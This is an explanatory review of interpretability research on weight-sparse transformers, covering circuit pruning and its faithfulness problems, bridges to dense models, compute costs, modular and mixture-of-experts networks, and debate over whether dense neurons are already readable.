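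For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote too early. When the rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, below the pass mark of 0.75, because the same quotation mark can open or close a string. The score rose to 0.83 when the rules could look back eight tokens.

### Bridges to dense models

Nobody uses the sparse models in practice, so their circuits are most valuable if they also explain ordinary dense models. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model to match the computations of an existing dense one.

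A bridge translates between the models' residual streams after the embedding and after each attention or feedforward block. One learned map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another does the reverse. Training adds three terms to the usual prediction loss. The first penalises translation errors. The second translates the dense model's activations at one bridge, runs the rest of the sparse model on them, and penalises differences from the dense model's prediction. The third does the same in the opposite direction. Training would ideally cover every way of switching between the models, but the number of combinations doubles with each block, so it uses only those with a single switch.

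A researcher can then change one readable channel in the sparse model and translate the change into a direction in the dense model. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks, using four-layer models.

The first test used a channel that distinguishes single from double quotes. The researchers gave the dense model a double-quoted string and added the translated difference between the channel's values for single and double quotes to the model's activations. The model's probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply.

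In the second task, the model had to predict a colon after `while True` and a new line after `return True`. The channel was strongly negative on lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. When the code ended in `return True`, pushing the dense model toward the `while True` value made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a partial edit of what the dense model represents about the line.

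Both tests show that a feature found in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that influences the dense model, but not that the dense model computes the feature with the same circuit. Because the sparse model was trained to match this particular dense model, the correspondence also doesn't show that separately trained models develop similar circuits.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared dense and sparse models without bridges. They used the same rule of keeping the largest weights, but on synthetic proof steps in the Lean proof language. The ten highest-ranked attention heads in each circuit appeared to overlap heavily between a dense model and one with 75% zeros, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. Groups of connections overlapped little, sometimes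 hardly more than expected by chance. Whether sparse and dense models share circuits therefore remains unsettled, even for tasks this simple.

### The cost of the zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. GPUs process matrices with scattered zeros inefficiently, so the program generally treats the matrices as if they were dense.

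Storing the trained weights is less of a problem. According to *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026), a common format for scattered weights takes 1.5 times as much memory as a dense matrix when half the weights are nonzero, because it has to record their positions. If one weight in a thousand were nonzero, the same format would take about 0.3% of the dense matrix's memory. Speeding up computation is harder, and in the paper's tests on a small Nvidia GPU, the programs for the most finely scattered zeros were slower than dense multiplication even when most of the weights were zero.

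Sparse weights also remove only part of the computation in training. Each step needs three matrix multiplications per layer. The first computes the output, the second sends the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes the weight updates. The first two involve the sparse weights, but the third multiplies two dense matrices, because the program must compute the update for every weight before selecting which weights to keep. In a dense layer, the three take about the same amount of computation, so eliminating the first two would still leave a third of the work. Adam also stores running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and attempts to discard most of these averages made training noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues think approximations could reduce the computation and storage needed, but they don't expect sparse models to match the efficiency of dense ones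 even on specialised chips. Such chips would need extra space for wiring to send each weight to its own destination.

*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for optimism about current hardware. It presents GPU programs that make models with scattered zeros substantially faster to train and use. The savings depend partly on how unevenly computation is spread across layers and pieces of text. Zeros in a weight matrix are the same for every text, so these gains may not carry over to models like Gao and colleagues'.

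Sparse models have limits besides computation. Their circuits for harder tasks spread some concepts over several nodes, which also have other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition may be useful, or the models may be too narrow, with thousands of units where sparse autoencoders have millions of features. They also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They aim for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. In late 2026, Barez and colleagues still described scaling as a challenge.

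Sheng and Fu's models are larger than that in one sense. They have about 416 million weights, of which roughly 40 million are nonzero at 90% sparsity and about 300 million at 25%. But they learned only nine kinds of proof task, and nobody has shown that their individual nodes are readable, so they don't overcome the limit Gao and colleagues encountered.

### Cheaper ways to get sparse circuits

One alternative is to rewrite the weights of a trained dense model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as a product of two sparse matrices. The method chooses these factors to reproduce the original layer's outputs on sample text, with a fixed limit on total nonzero entries. The coordinates between the two factors become the units of the circuit. Each connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers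 can ablate it like a neuron.

Researchers replaced all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model, using 26.8 million nonzero weights in total. They then trained the nonzero weights further, keeping the zeros fixed, and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch.

| Method | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors, no further training | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
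| Sparse factors, further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse model from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 |

The rewritten model needed less than 1% of the text to reach the same loss as the model trained from scratch, although it also benefited from GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally small. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch did little or no harm to its performance, so the search hadn't found a necessary mechanism. The rewritten model's circuits passed the same test.

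This doesn't show that rewriting gives circuits as clean as Gao and colleagues'. Only about 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in theirs, and the model trained from scratch had no activation sparsity. Yan and colleagues also caution that their units aren't always monosemantic or independent.

Their control experiment does isolate the effect of sparse factors. Any matrix can be written exactly as a product of two dense ones, and they factored one GPT-2 matrix like this in two ways. Both gave circuits with more edges than the sparse factors did. Part of the difference again comes from counting edges, since each dense unit has thousands of them. They repeated the tests with sparse factors on single matrices in larger models, up to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, and again found smaller circuits than competing methods did. But replacing one matrix in a large model is much easier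 than replacing them all, because the errors don't accumulate from layer to layer.

Other methods leave the weights dense and make something else sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training an existing model with a penalty that removes most of the links between tokens in its attention layers, while holding the loss steady. Fewer heads and edges then account for the model's behavior on each task. Sparse attention shows which tokens exchange information but not how the layers process it, so the paper proposes sparse weights as a complement.

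Mack and colleagues use sparse activations in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They estimate that training it takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training a dense model of similar capability, far less than the 100 to 1,000 times for sparse weights. Much of the extra compute goes to processing more text, since the sparse model was trained on 20 billion tokens to reach about the same loss as a dense one trained on 3 billion. But its features still interact through dense matrices, so it lacks the short lists of connections that made the string-closing circuit easy to read.

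## Checks on the explanations drawn from sparse models

A circuit can be small, readable and good at its task without being the mechanism the full model uses. Jacob Drori looked for this problem in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong forum post dated 9 February 2026. Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' main experiment on English text, then compared the pruned circuits with the models they came from.

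### Repeating the experiment on stories

Drori trained four two-layer transformers on simple stories. One was dense, with 1.4 million weights. The other three were wider but sparse, with between one weight in 64 and one in 500 nonzero, which left 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. The models had three tasks:

- Choose "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach,".
- Choose "him" or "her" after a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the pronoun refers to the first name.
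- End a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop.

On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Gao and colleagues measured circuits by counting edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. Drori counted nodes instead, which removes that advantage, and the sparse models usually still had smaller circuits. This result can't confirm the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found, because that figure refers to edges. Drori's comparison is also looser than the original because the four models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

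The circuits looked interpretable. In the punctuation circuit, an attention head adds a positive signal for question words such as "do" and a negative one for pronouns such as "you", and it gives more weight to earlier words. A positive total suggests a question. For example, if the signals are +1 and −1 and the first and second words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, "do you" gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "you do" gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2.

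### Evidence that the full model works differently

Drori's simplest check was to prune a model for a task that makes no sense. The target word was "is" after a prompt with a male name and "when" after one with a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No story follows this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task of predicting "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes at a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. But 30 nodes is still few, so finding a small circuit for a task is weak evidence that the model had a mechanism for it.

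Another check compared attention patterns in the full model and the pruned circuit. In the full model, one attention head attends from the end of the prompt to the name, which is a sensible way to choose a pronoun. The pruned circuit uses the same head but keeps none of its query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In an eight-word prompt, averaging leaves an eighth of the name's signal, which still has the right sign. Someone who read only the pruned circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

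Pruning also changed what individual nodes represent. One node in a circuit that predicts "him" or "her" is positive for male names in the full model and close to zero for other words. After pruning, the same node is negative for female names. In the pruned model, another node's value at the end of the prompt indicates the gender of the first name, and the node lowers the score of "him" accordingly. In the full model, its value at that position doesn't depend on the first name. A node in the punctuation circuit detects questions only after pruning.

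Because of these changes, a label based on a node's activity in the pruned model may be wrong for the full model, even if the diagram correctly shows which nodes the circuit contains. Gao and colleagues examined some nodes on ordinary code in the full model, including the output channel of the string-closing circuit. This kind of check can reveal such errors.

Drori's last test used prompts slightly different from those used for pruning. In the pruning data for "him" or "her", the two names always had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore choose the pronoun that matches the first name, which is correct, or the one that doesn't match the second name, which is a shortcut.

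| Prompt | Match the first name | Avoid the second name's gender |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | him | her |

The full model was right on 89% of prompts with opposite genders and 81% of prompts with the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits implemented only the shortcut, giving the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

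Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would presumably fix this example, but researchers won't always know which alternatives their prompts fail to separate. The shortcut may also be a real part of the full model that usually contributes less than the correct mechanism. Even then, a circuit with only the shortcut wrongly predicts what the model will do. The variation between runs is also a problem, because a researcher who prunes once could find either mechanism.

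### How removing nodes can create a mechanism

One detail of the method that helps explain these failures is the value that replaces a removed node. Gao and colleagues use the node's average activation, while Drori used zero for most of the work because it usually gave much smaller circuits. If a node's activation varies between 4 and 6 and averages 5, replacing it with 5 removes only the variation. Replacing it with 0 also removes a constant signal that later nodes normally receive, which can change how those nodes behave.

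Drori later wrote that pruning with averages instead of zeros might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. The failures are therefore direct evidence against pruning with zeros, but only a reason to be suspicious of Gao and colleagues' circuits. Zeros may not generally give smaller circuits either, since another researcher commented on the post that averages usually gave smaller ones.

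The other detail is layer normalisation, which divides a transformer's activations by their overall size. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 to the direction that favours "her", and the final activation vector has size 40. After normalisation, the signal for "her" is 10/40 = 0.25. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes but shrinks the vector to size 2, the signal is 1/2 = 0.5. The pruned model then favours "her" more strongly than the full model does, even though it keeps only a tenth of the original contribution.

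Drori tested this explanation by keeping the full model's divisors during pruning. In the example, the single node would then contribute only 1/40 = 0.025, so the circuit would need more nodes. The circuits did become much larger. They also did better on same-gender prompts in the larger of the two sparse models tested, but worse in the smaller one, so keeping the divisors doesn't solve the whole problem. Drori had tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task, so an unlucky choice could have affected all 100 runs.

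Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed but takes no position on whether sparse training is worthwhile. The two questions are connected because pruning also produced the main evidence that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori recommends finding a better measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

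Choosing that measure is difficult. Drori tried ranking a model's nodes by how much removing each one raised the task loss, then counting how many of the top 20 appeared in the circuit. All the circuits examined scored poorly. But many of the nodes missing from the circuits were active on most text and had no clear meaning, so they may just keep the activations in their normal range, as a constant would.

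### What the original study claimed

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits aren't fully faithful. They compare the circuits with the standard of causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping activations that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. If a neuron indicates only that the text is inside a double-quoted string, its value in one such string should work equally well in another. Any node that is irrelevant under the explanation should be able to take any value it has on ordinary text. The circuits met the first requirement on some tasks but not consistently. The second was much harder to meet than the test with averages, which tries only one value for each node.

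They defend using averages by arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help. If so, the method would make circuits look larger than necessary, but would seldom make a bad circuit look good. Drori's nonsense task weakens this argument, at least for zeros, because an optimiser can search through many unnatural states for one that happens to help.

Gao and colleagues' necessity test shows that the full model depends on the circuit's nodes, but a node can be necessary and still have a different function after pruning. Their bracket experiments are better evidence against Drori's objection, because the mistakes they predicted from the circuit also appeared in the unpruned model.

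Averages do have one advantage over activation patching, a common alternative that swaps activations between two similar prompts. In the task about a variable's type, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations never changes the name, and patching misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Gao and colleagues found that patching made it easier to get good scores but gave less satisfactory circuits.

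### Removing only some of the other nodes

Pruning usually tests a circuit only with every node outside it turned off. Suppose node A adds 3 to the score of "her" and node B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the search for a circuit can drop both. Removing only A lowers the score by 3, which shows that A matters. In a large network, a search can use many such cancellations to get almost any required result from a few nodes.

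In the discussion of Drori's post, a researcher who works on splitting model weights into simpler parts (parameter decomposition) suggested testing a circuit by removing only some of the nodes outside it. The subset can be chosen at random or by an adversary, a second optimiser that makes the loss as high as possible. The circuit passes only if it still performs the task. The adversary needs limits because it could otherwise break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in individual inputs. One limit is to require a single subset for a whole batch of text.

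*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a dense language model with 67 million parameters, using parts of its weight matrices as nodes. After "The princess lost", the full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Ordinary pruning kept only six parts and raised the probability to 0.895. When an adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability fell below 0.0005.

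In this case, pruning with random subsets alone was not enough. It kept 14 parts, and the adversary still pushed the probability below 0.0005. Pruning with both random and adversarial subsets kept 150 parts, and the probability stayed at 0.443 under the adversary.

The six parts formed two plausible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other detecting the verb. These pathways were also prominent in the circuit of 150 parts, and the six parts still predicted "her" when "lady" replaced "princess". But they left out other computations that would push the model toward different words. If a circuit assigns the right word a much higher probability than the full model does, it may be missing such computations.

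The adversarial test can also reveal a dependence that ordinary pruning hides. In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket after `<u,v`. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the relevant parts of one attention layer from the full model, the probability of `>` fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same parts from a circuit of 158 parts. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed close to 1, which wrongly suggested that the attention layer didn't matter. With everything outside the circuit removed adversarially instead, the probability was 0.021, close to the full model's result.

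In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that these results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. The results also show that a more faithful circuit can be harder to explain. The princess circuit has 150 parts and is 25 times as large as the one from ordinary pruning, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain every part.

The size of a circuit also depends on the strength of the adversary. During pruning, the adversary had four steps to find a damaging subset. In a separate test of the whole decomposition, the reconstructed model roughly matched the original after 20 adversarial steps but failed badly after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that resisting every possible adversary isn't desirable, so someone has to choose how much resistance to require.

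These experiments used a dense model. Gao and colleagues' comparison between sparse and dense models still needs to be repeated with adversarial pruning. Sparse models might keep their advantage, since each node has fewer connections through which other nodes can interfere, but their circuits would probably be larger than those in the original diagrams.

### Explaining one weight at a time

In their July 2026 study, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim change a single weight and leave the rest of the model intact. They don't assemble a circuit, so their method can't create a new mechanism by removing hundreds of nodes at once.

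For each weight, a language model received the positions that accounted for 90% of the total change in predictions when that weight was removed. It wrote 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, each a short Python function that checks nearby tokens.

Two numbers measure how well a rule works. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is restored only where the rule applies. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ is its loss without the weight, and L₁ is its loss after one of these partial restorations, each share is

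1 − (L₁ − L)/(L₀ − L).

In this example, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.00040:

| Where the weight is present | Increase in loss | Share of damage undone |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.00040 | 0% |
| Only where the rule applies | 0.00004 | 90% (recovery) |
| Only where the rule doesn't apply | 0.00032 | 20% (inverse) |

The two shares don't have to add up to 100%, because a change at one token can affect predictions at later tokens. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery (here 0.90) and one minus inverse (here 0.80). A score of 0.75 or more passes, so this rule passes with 0.80.

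A third number, coverage, is the fraction of positions where the rule applies, and it can't exceed one half. Without this limit, a rule that applied at a random 95% of positions would have a recovery of about 95% and an inverse of about 5%, so it would score 0.95 even though it explains nothing. The limit keeps the scores of random rules to at most about 0.5.

The best of 100 rules could also easily fit by chance, so a weight counted only if its rule held on the ten further samples of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared Gao and colleagues' model and two of Drori's with Pythia-70M, a small dense model trained on general text.

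| Model | Training text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | Python | 15% |
| Drori, sparse | stories | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | general text | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, apparently from a less strict count that doesn't require the score to be reliable across samples. The version presented at the ICML machine learning conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for a single check on new text, which are 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. The stricter requirement roughly halves the sparse rates and removes most of the dense rates, which widens the relative gap.

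Across repeated text samples, stable differences between weights accounted for about 85 to 90% of the variation in scores in the sparse models and 47% in Pythia. The rest of the variation in Pythia depended on which text the researchers happened to sample.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact percentages. Pass rates changed by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, with stronger language models finding more successful rules. The ranking stayed the same for all four language models tested and for different pass marks. Part of the gap between Gao and colleagues' model and Pythia could come from the text, since code may suit simple rules about tokens better than general English does. The comparison between the two models trained on stories avoids this problem.

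About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model, and 90% in Drori's sparse model, still failed the strict test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that most parameters of a sparse model are explained if the zeros are included, but a zero weight needs no explanation in any model, and only the nonzero weights affect the model's output.

Some failures reflect limits of the test. A weight with a tiny effect is hard to score because numerical noise can be as large as the effect. Testing weights by removing them one at a time could also miss redundant ones, since removing one of two weights that do the same job may change very little. Pruning can instead miss a node's importance when other nodes cancel its effect.

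When a neuron's weights can be explained, they sometimes reveal more than a description of the neuron as a whole. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules found for them include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A label such as "detects digits" would not capture these differences.

A neuron in Drori's sparse model seems to detect verbs of speech. Of its 86 nonzero input weights, 66 had effects too small to measure. Among the other 20, six make the neuron more active on words such as "said" and "whispered", three make it less active on words such as "thought" and "believed", and seven respond to punctuation. Another weight seems to suppress the neuron on "would" and "could", but its rule scored only 0.27 and failed the test, so that interpretation rests mostly on the weight's similarity to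 the neighbouring weights.

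## Pruned, block-diagonal and mixture-of-experts networks

Gao and colleagues used a lot of computation to get zero weights that make a model readable. Engineers more often set weights to zero to save computation, and they also build networks that use only some of their weights on each input. If these kinds of sparsity had the same effect, many existing models would already be easier to interpret.

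### Pruning after training

Pruning usually means training a dense network, deleting its smallest weights and training the rest a little longer. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, asked whether the deleted weights had obscured a simpler computation. They used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have labelled as, for example, "grass" or "car". A unit counts as readable if the shared area is more than 5% of the combined area. This standard is lenient: two 100-pixel regions that share only 10 pixels score 10/190, or 5.3%.

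The researchers used ResNet-50, an image classifier. They deleted 20% of its weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, trained again, and repeated the cycle. Accuracy and the number of readable units among the 2,048 they examined both held steady until about 17% of the weights were left, then declined. Pruning therefore didn't improve readability. With 89% of the weights gone, nearly 80% of the originally readable units were still readable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept.

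One reason may be that the ReLUs had already made the neurons a privileged basis, so zeroing weights added little. The pruning was also mild compared with Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, which keep one weight in a thousand. Network dissection scores only individual units, so it would miss any improvement in circuits. A unit that loses nine-tenths of its connections gets the same score as before if it responds to the same images.

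Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, studied language models with one to two billion parameters. They deleted up to 60% of the weights without retraining, using two methods. One deletes the smallest weights, and the other, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the smallest products. They then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual streams of the original and pruned models. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

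| Model | Weights deleted | Features surviving, smallest weights deleted | Features surviving, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30% | 52% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 21% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51% | 71% |

Rarely active features seemed to survive pruning best. When Borobia and colleagues deleted the smallest 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth.

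These percentages are hard to interpret because SAEs are unstable. Two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. Borobia and colleagues take the gap between 4% and the survival rates as a sign that they measured real effects of pruning. But pruning a model should not make its features match the original's better than two SAEs trained on the original match each other, so much of the matching probably comes from starting both SAEs at the same random values. This could also explain the result for rare features, which may stay close to their shared starting point because training adjusts a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active. Surviving features also mattered no more than lost ones, since ablating either kind changed the model's predictions by nearly the same amount.

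An existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Gemma 3 still reconstructed the model's activations accurately after pruning had left the model unable to predict text. Removing half the weights with Wanda, a pruning method, raised the share of variance the SAE failed to explain from only 1.1% to 2.4%, but it raised the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token) from 64 to 34,020.

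Both methods scatter the zeros. A literature search found no study of features or circuits in language models pruned to have two zeros in every four weights, the pattern that recent GPUs support.

### Training a network to split into modules

Pruning doesn't automatically divide a network into separate parts. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) measured how easily a network's neurons split into weakly connected groups. In networks trained on random data, pruning made the neurons easier to split, but no easier than those of a random network with the same distribution of weights. The study attributes modules to what a network learns or memorises.

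Other researchers have trained for modules directly. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, which produced modular networks on many simple tasks. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, push each layer toward a block-diagonal matrix instead. They divide the layer's inputs and outputs into groups, pair each input group with an output group, and calculate

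C = (sum of squared weights within pairs) / (sum of all squared weights).

For the matrix [3 1; 1 3], with one input and one output in each group, C = 18/20 = 0.9. Training rewards a high C as well as accuracy, and a matrix with C = 1 is exactly block-diagonal. Without this reward, the best division of an image classifier into two modules reached a C of only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. Golechha and colleagues assign neurons to groups by index number, which is arbitrary before training, and training determines which features each group handles.

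To measure circuits, they repeatedly deleted connections that contributed little to recognising one category. Across the ten categories of CIFAR-10, the ordinary network's circuits had 33% to 90% more weights than the modular network's, with an average of 61%. On handwritten digits the average difference was about 38%. Gao and colleagues found a much larger, sixteenfold reduction, although the two studies used different methods of pruning and counting. Part of the modular network's advantage again comes from counting weights, because its connections between groups are close to zero and pruning can remove them with almost no effect on performance.

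The modules also specialised. One of the four modules in the CIFAR-10 network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. Golechha and colleagues tested this by setting the other modules' activations to zero, the kind of ablation that produced misleading circuits in Drori's experiments. A one-layer transformer whose matrices were all block-diagonal learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly. Its embeddings looked much like those of ordinary networks trained on the task, so it probably used the same algorithm.

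They also fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model with modular feedforward matrices, then ran each of the four modules alone on examples that the full model got right. All four failed on about 30% of these examples in the ordinary model and about 1% in the modular one. A single module was therefore nearly always enough in the modular model, but the method split only the feedforward matrices, so the attention layers may have done much of the computation.

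Golechha and colleagues argue that modules also leave less room for superposition. By a standard result, at least about exp(ε²n/8) nearly orthogonal directions fit in n dimensions, where ε is the tolerated distortion. For ε = 0.5, this lower bound is about 80 trillion directions in 1,024 dimensions but only about 12,000 in total across four separate blocks of 256. The comparison assumes that each feature stays within one block, which a block-diagonal matrix doesn't guarantee. For example, the identity matrix is block-diagonal however the dimensions are divided, and it leaves every direction unchanged, including those that span several blocks.

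### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feedforward block with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, and the layer runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs. If a layer has 16 experts of a million weights each and runs one expert per token, it stores 16 million weights but uses one million for each token. Each expert is an ordinary dense block, so none of its weights has to be zero. Its neurons have as many connections to the residual stream as those of a dense model of the same width, but they compute only on the tokens the router sends them.

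*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) adapts Elhage and colleagues' toy model by adding a router and several small autoencoders. A network with three two-dimensional experts represented 8 of 20 features, while a dense network with six dimensions represented 10. Features in different experts can't interfere because this network runs only one expert at a time.

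They then gave 100 features a total of 20 dimensions and divided the dimensions among 1, 4, 10 or 20 experts. More experts meant less superposition, and the divided networks tended toward one feature per dimension. The dense network still reconstructed its input more accurately at every level of feature sparsity, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In the dense toy model, a small change in a feature's importance or sparsity can abruptly change whether the model ignores the feature, gives it its own dimension or makes it share one. These transitions were more gradual with several experts.

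Chaudhari and colleagues call features with little superposition monosemantic, whether or not they line up with a neuron. Their experts apply no nonlinearity to the hidden coordinates, so rotating those coordinates leaves the output unchanged, and an expert with two or more dimensions has no privileged basis. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists orthogonal features that don't align with neurons as one of three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. The toy experiments therefore show less overlap between features but don't test whether neurons are interpretable.

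Many of the toy experts also failed to specialise. Among 1,000 experts from networks with ordinary random starting weights, 461 had no feature free of superposition. In principle, a network could avoid superposition by having a separate expert for every set of features that can be active together. With 100 features and at most three active at once, that would take 161,700 experts.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the effect in 12 real language models, using 58 concepts that included parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to recognise it from the activations of 1 to 64 neurons. If a classifier using one neuron does nearly as well as one using 64, that neuron represents the concept by itself. This was often true in the experts and much less often in dense models. Total size doesn't explain the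 difference, since OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Models that ran a smaller fraction of their experts also tended to do better.

However, the comparison is uneven, because a dense model's classifier is tested on all the sampled tokens, while an expert's classifier is tested only on those the router sent to that expert. Herbst and colleagues balanced the sample between examples and non-examples of the concept, but routing can undo the balance. They scored classifiers by F1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are examples with the share of examples that are flagged. A classifier that ignores the neuron and always answers "yes" scores 0.67 on a balanced sample, but 0.95 if 90% of an expert's tokens are examples. The method also keeps the best result from all layers and experts, which favours models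 with many experts.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a later LessWrong post by inneratom-ai (2026), supports this concern. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective on those groups as on the router's. Much of the apparent clarity in these models therefore comes from sorting the tokens, and sorting might make neurons in a dense model look clearer too.

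The sorting may be useful because it lets researchers describe whole experts. Herbst and colleagues had a language model label hundreds of experts, then tested whether another model could use the labels to tell texts that strongly activated an expert from texts that activated others. Most labels scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert in OLMoE, for example, mainly closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The researchers also wrote prompts to suit particular experts, and those experts were usually among the top eight contributors to the expected word. On prompts written for other experts, the router didn't select them about 80% of the time. The labels describe when an expert runs and what it promotes, but they don't explain how its dense weights compute the result.

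Mack and colleagues' parity bottleneck layers apply similar routing to features instead of blocks of weights. The layer scores a first group of fixed directions, keeps the best matches, and then scores only the directions that a fixed hierarchy links to them. The selected features are the only input to the next feedforward block, so that block can't use anything they leave out. An SAE trained afterward, by contrast, can miss information that the network uses. The directions are left untrained on the hypothesis that any nearly orthogonal set will acquire interpretable features if the network can use only a few directions at a time.

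The results partly support this. On three tasks with known circuits, Mack and colleagues could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with SAEs. The features also showed almost no absorption, an SAE problem in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. But automatically written descriptions fit them less well, scoring 0.80 compared with 0.86 and 0.89 for two kinds of SAE. Interpretability was also worse when they placed the bottleneck before attention layers.

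### Are dense neurons already readable?

All these comparisons assume that ordinary dense networks are hard to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. A well-known example was a set of dog neurons in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that also seemed to store information about cars. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, reports that no later neuron reads the car information from the combination.

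Almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural changes developed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. Afterwards, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons. If superposition were the main reason neurons are hard to interpret, the small networks should instead have had neurons that combined unrelated things.

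For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, a dense model. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, so the estimates treat each sign as a separate half-neuron. About 90% of these half-neurons had one main function, 7% had two related ones, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Mixture-of-experts models looked similar. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on the minimum activation counted and on how one function is defined. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". This history suggests a gradual extension of one idea, though someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

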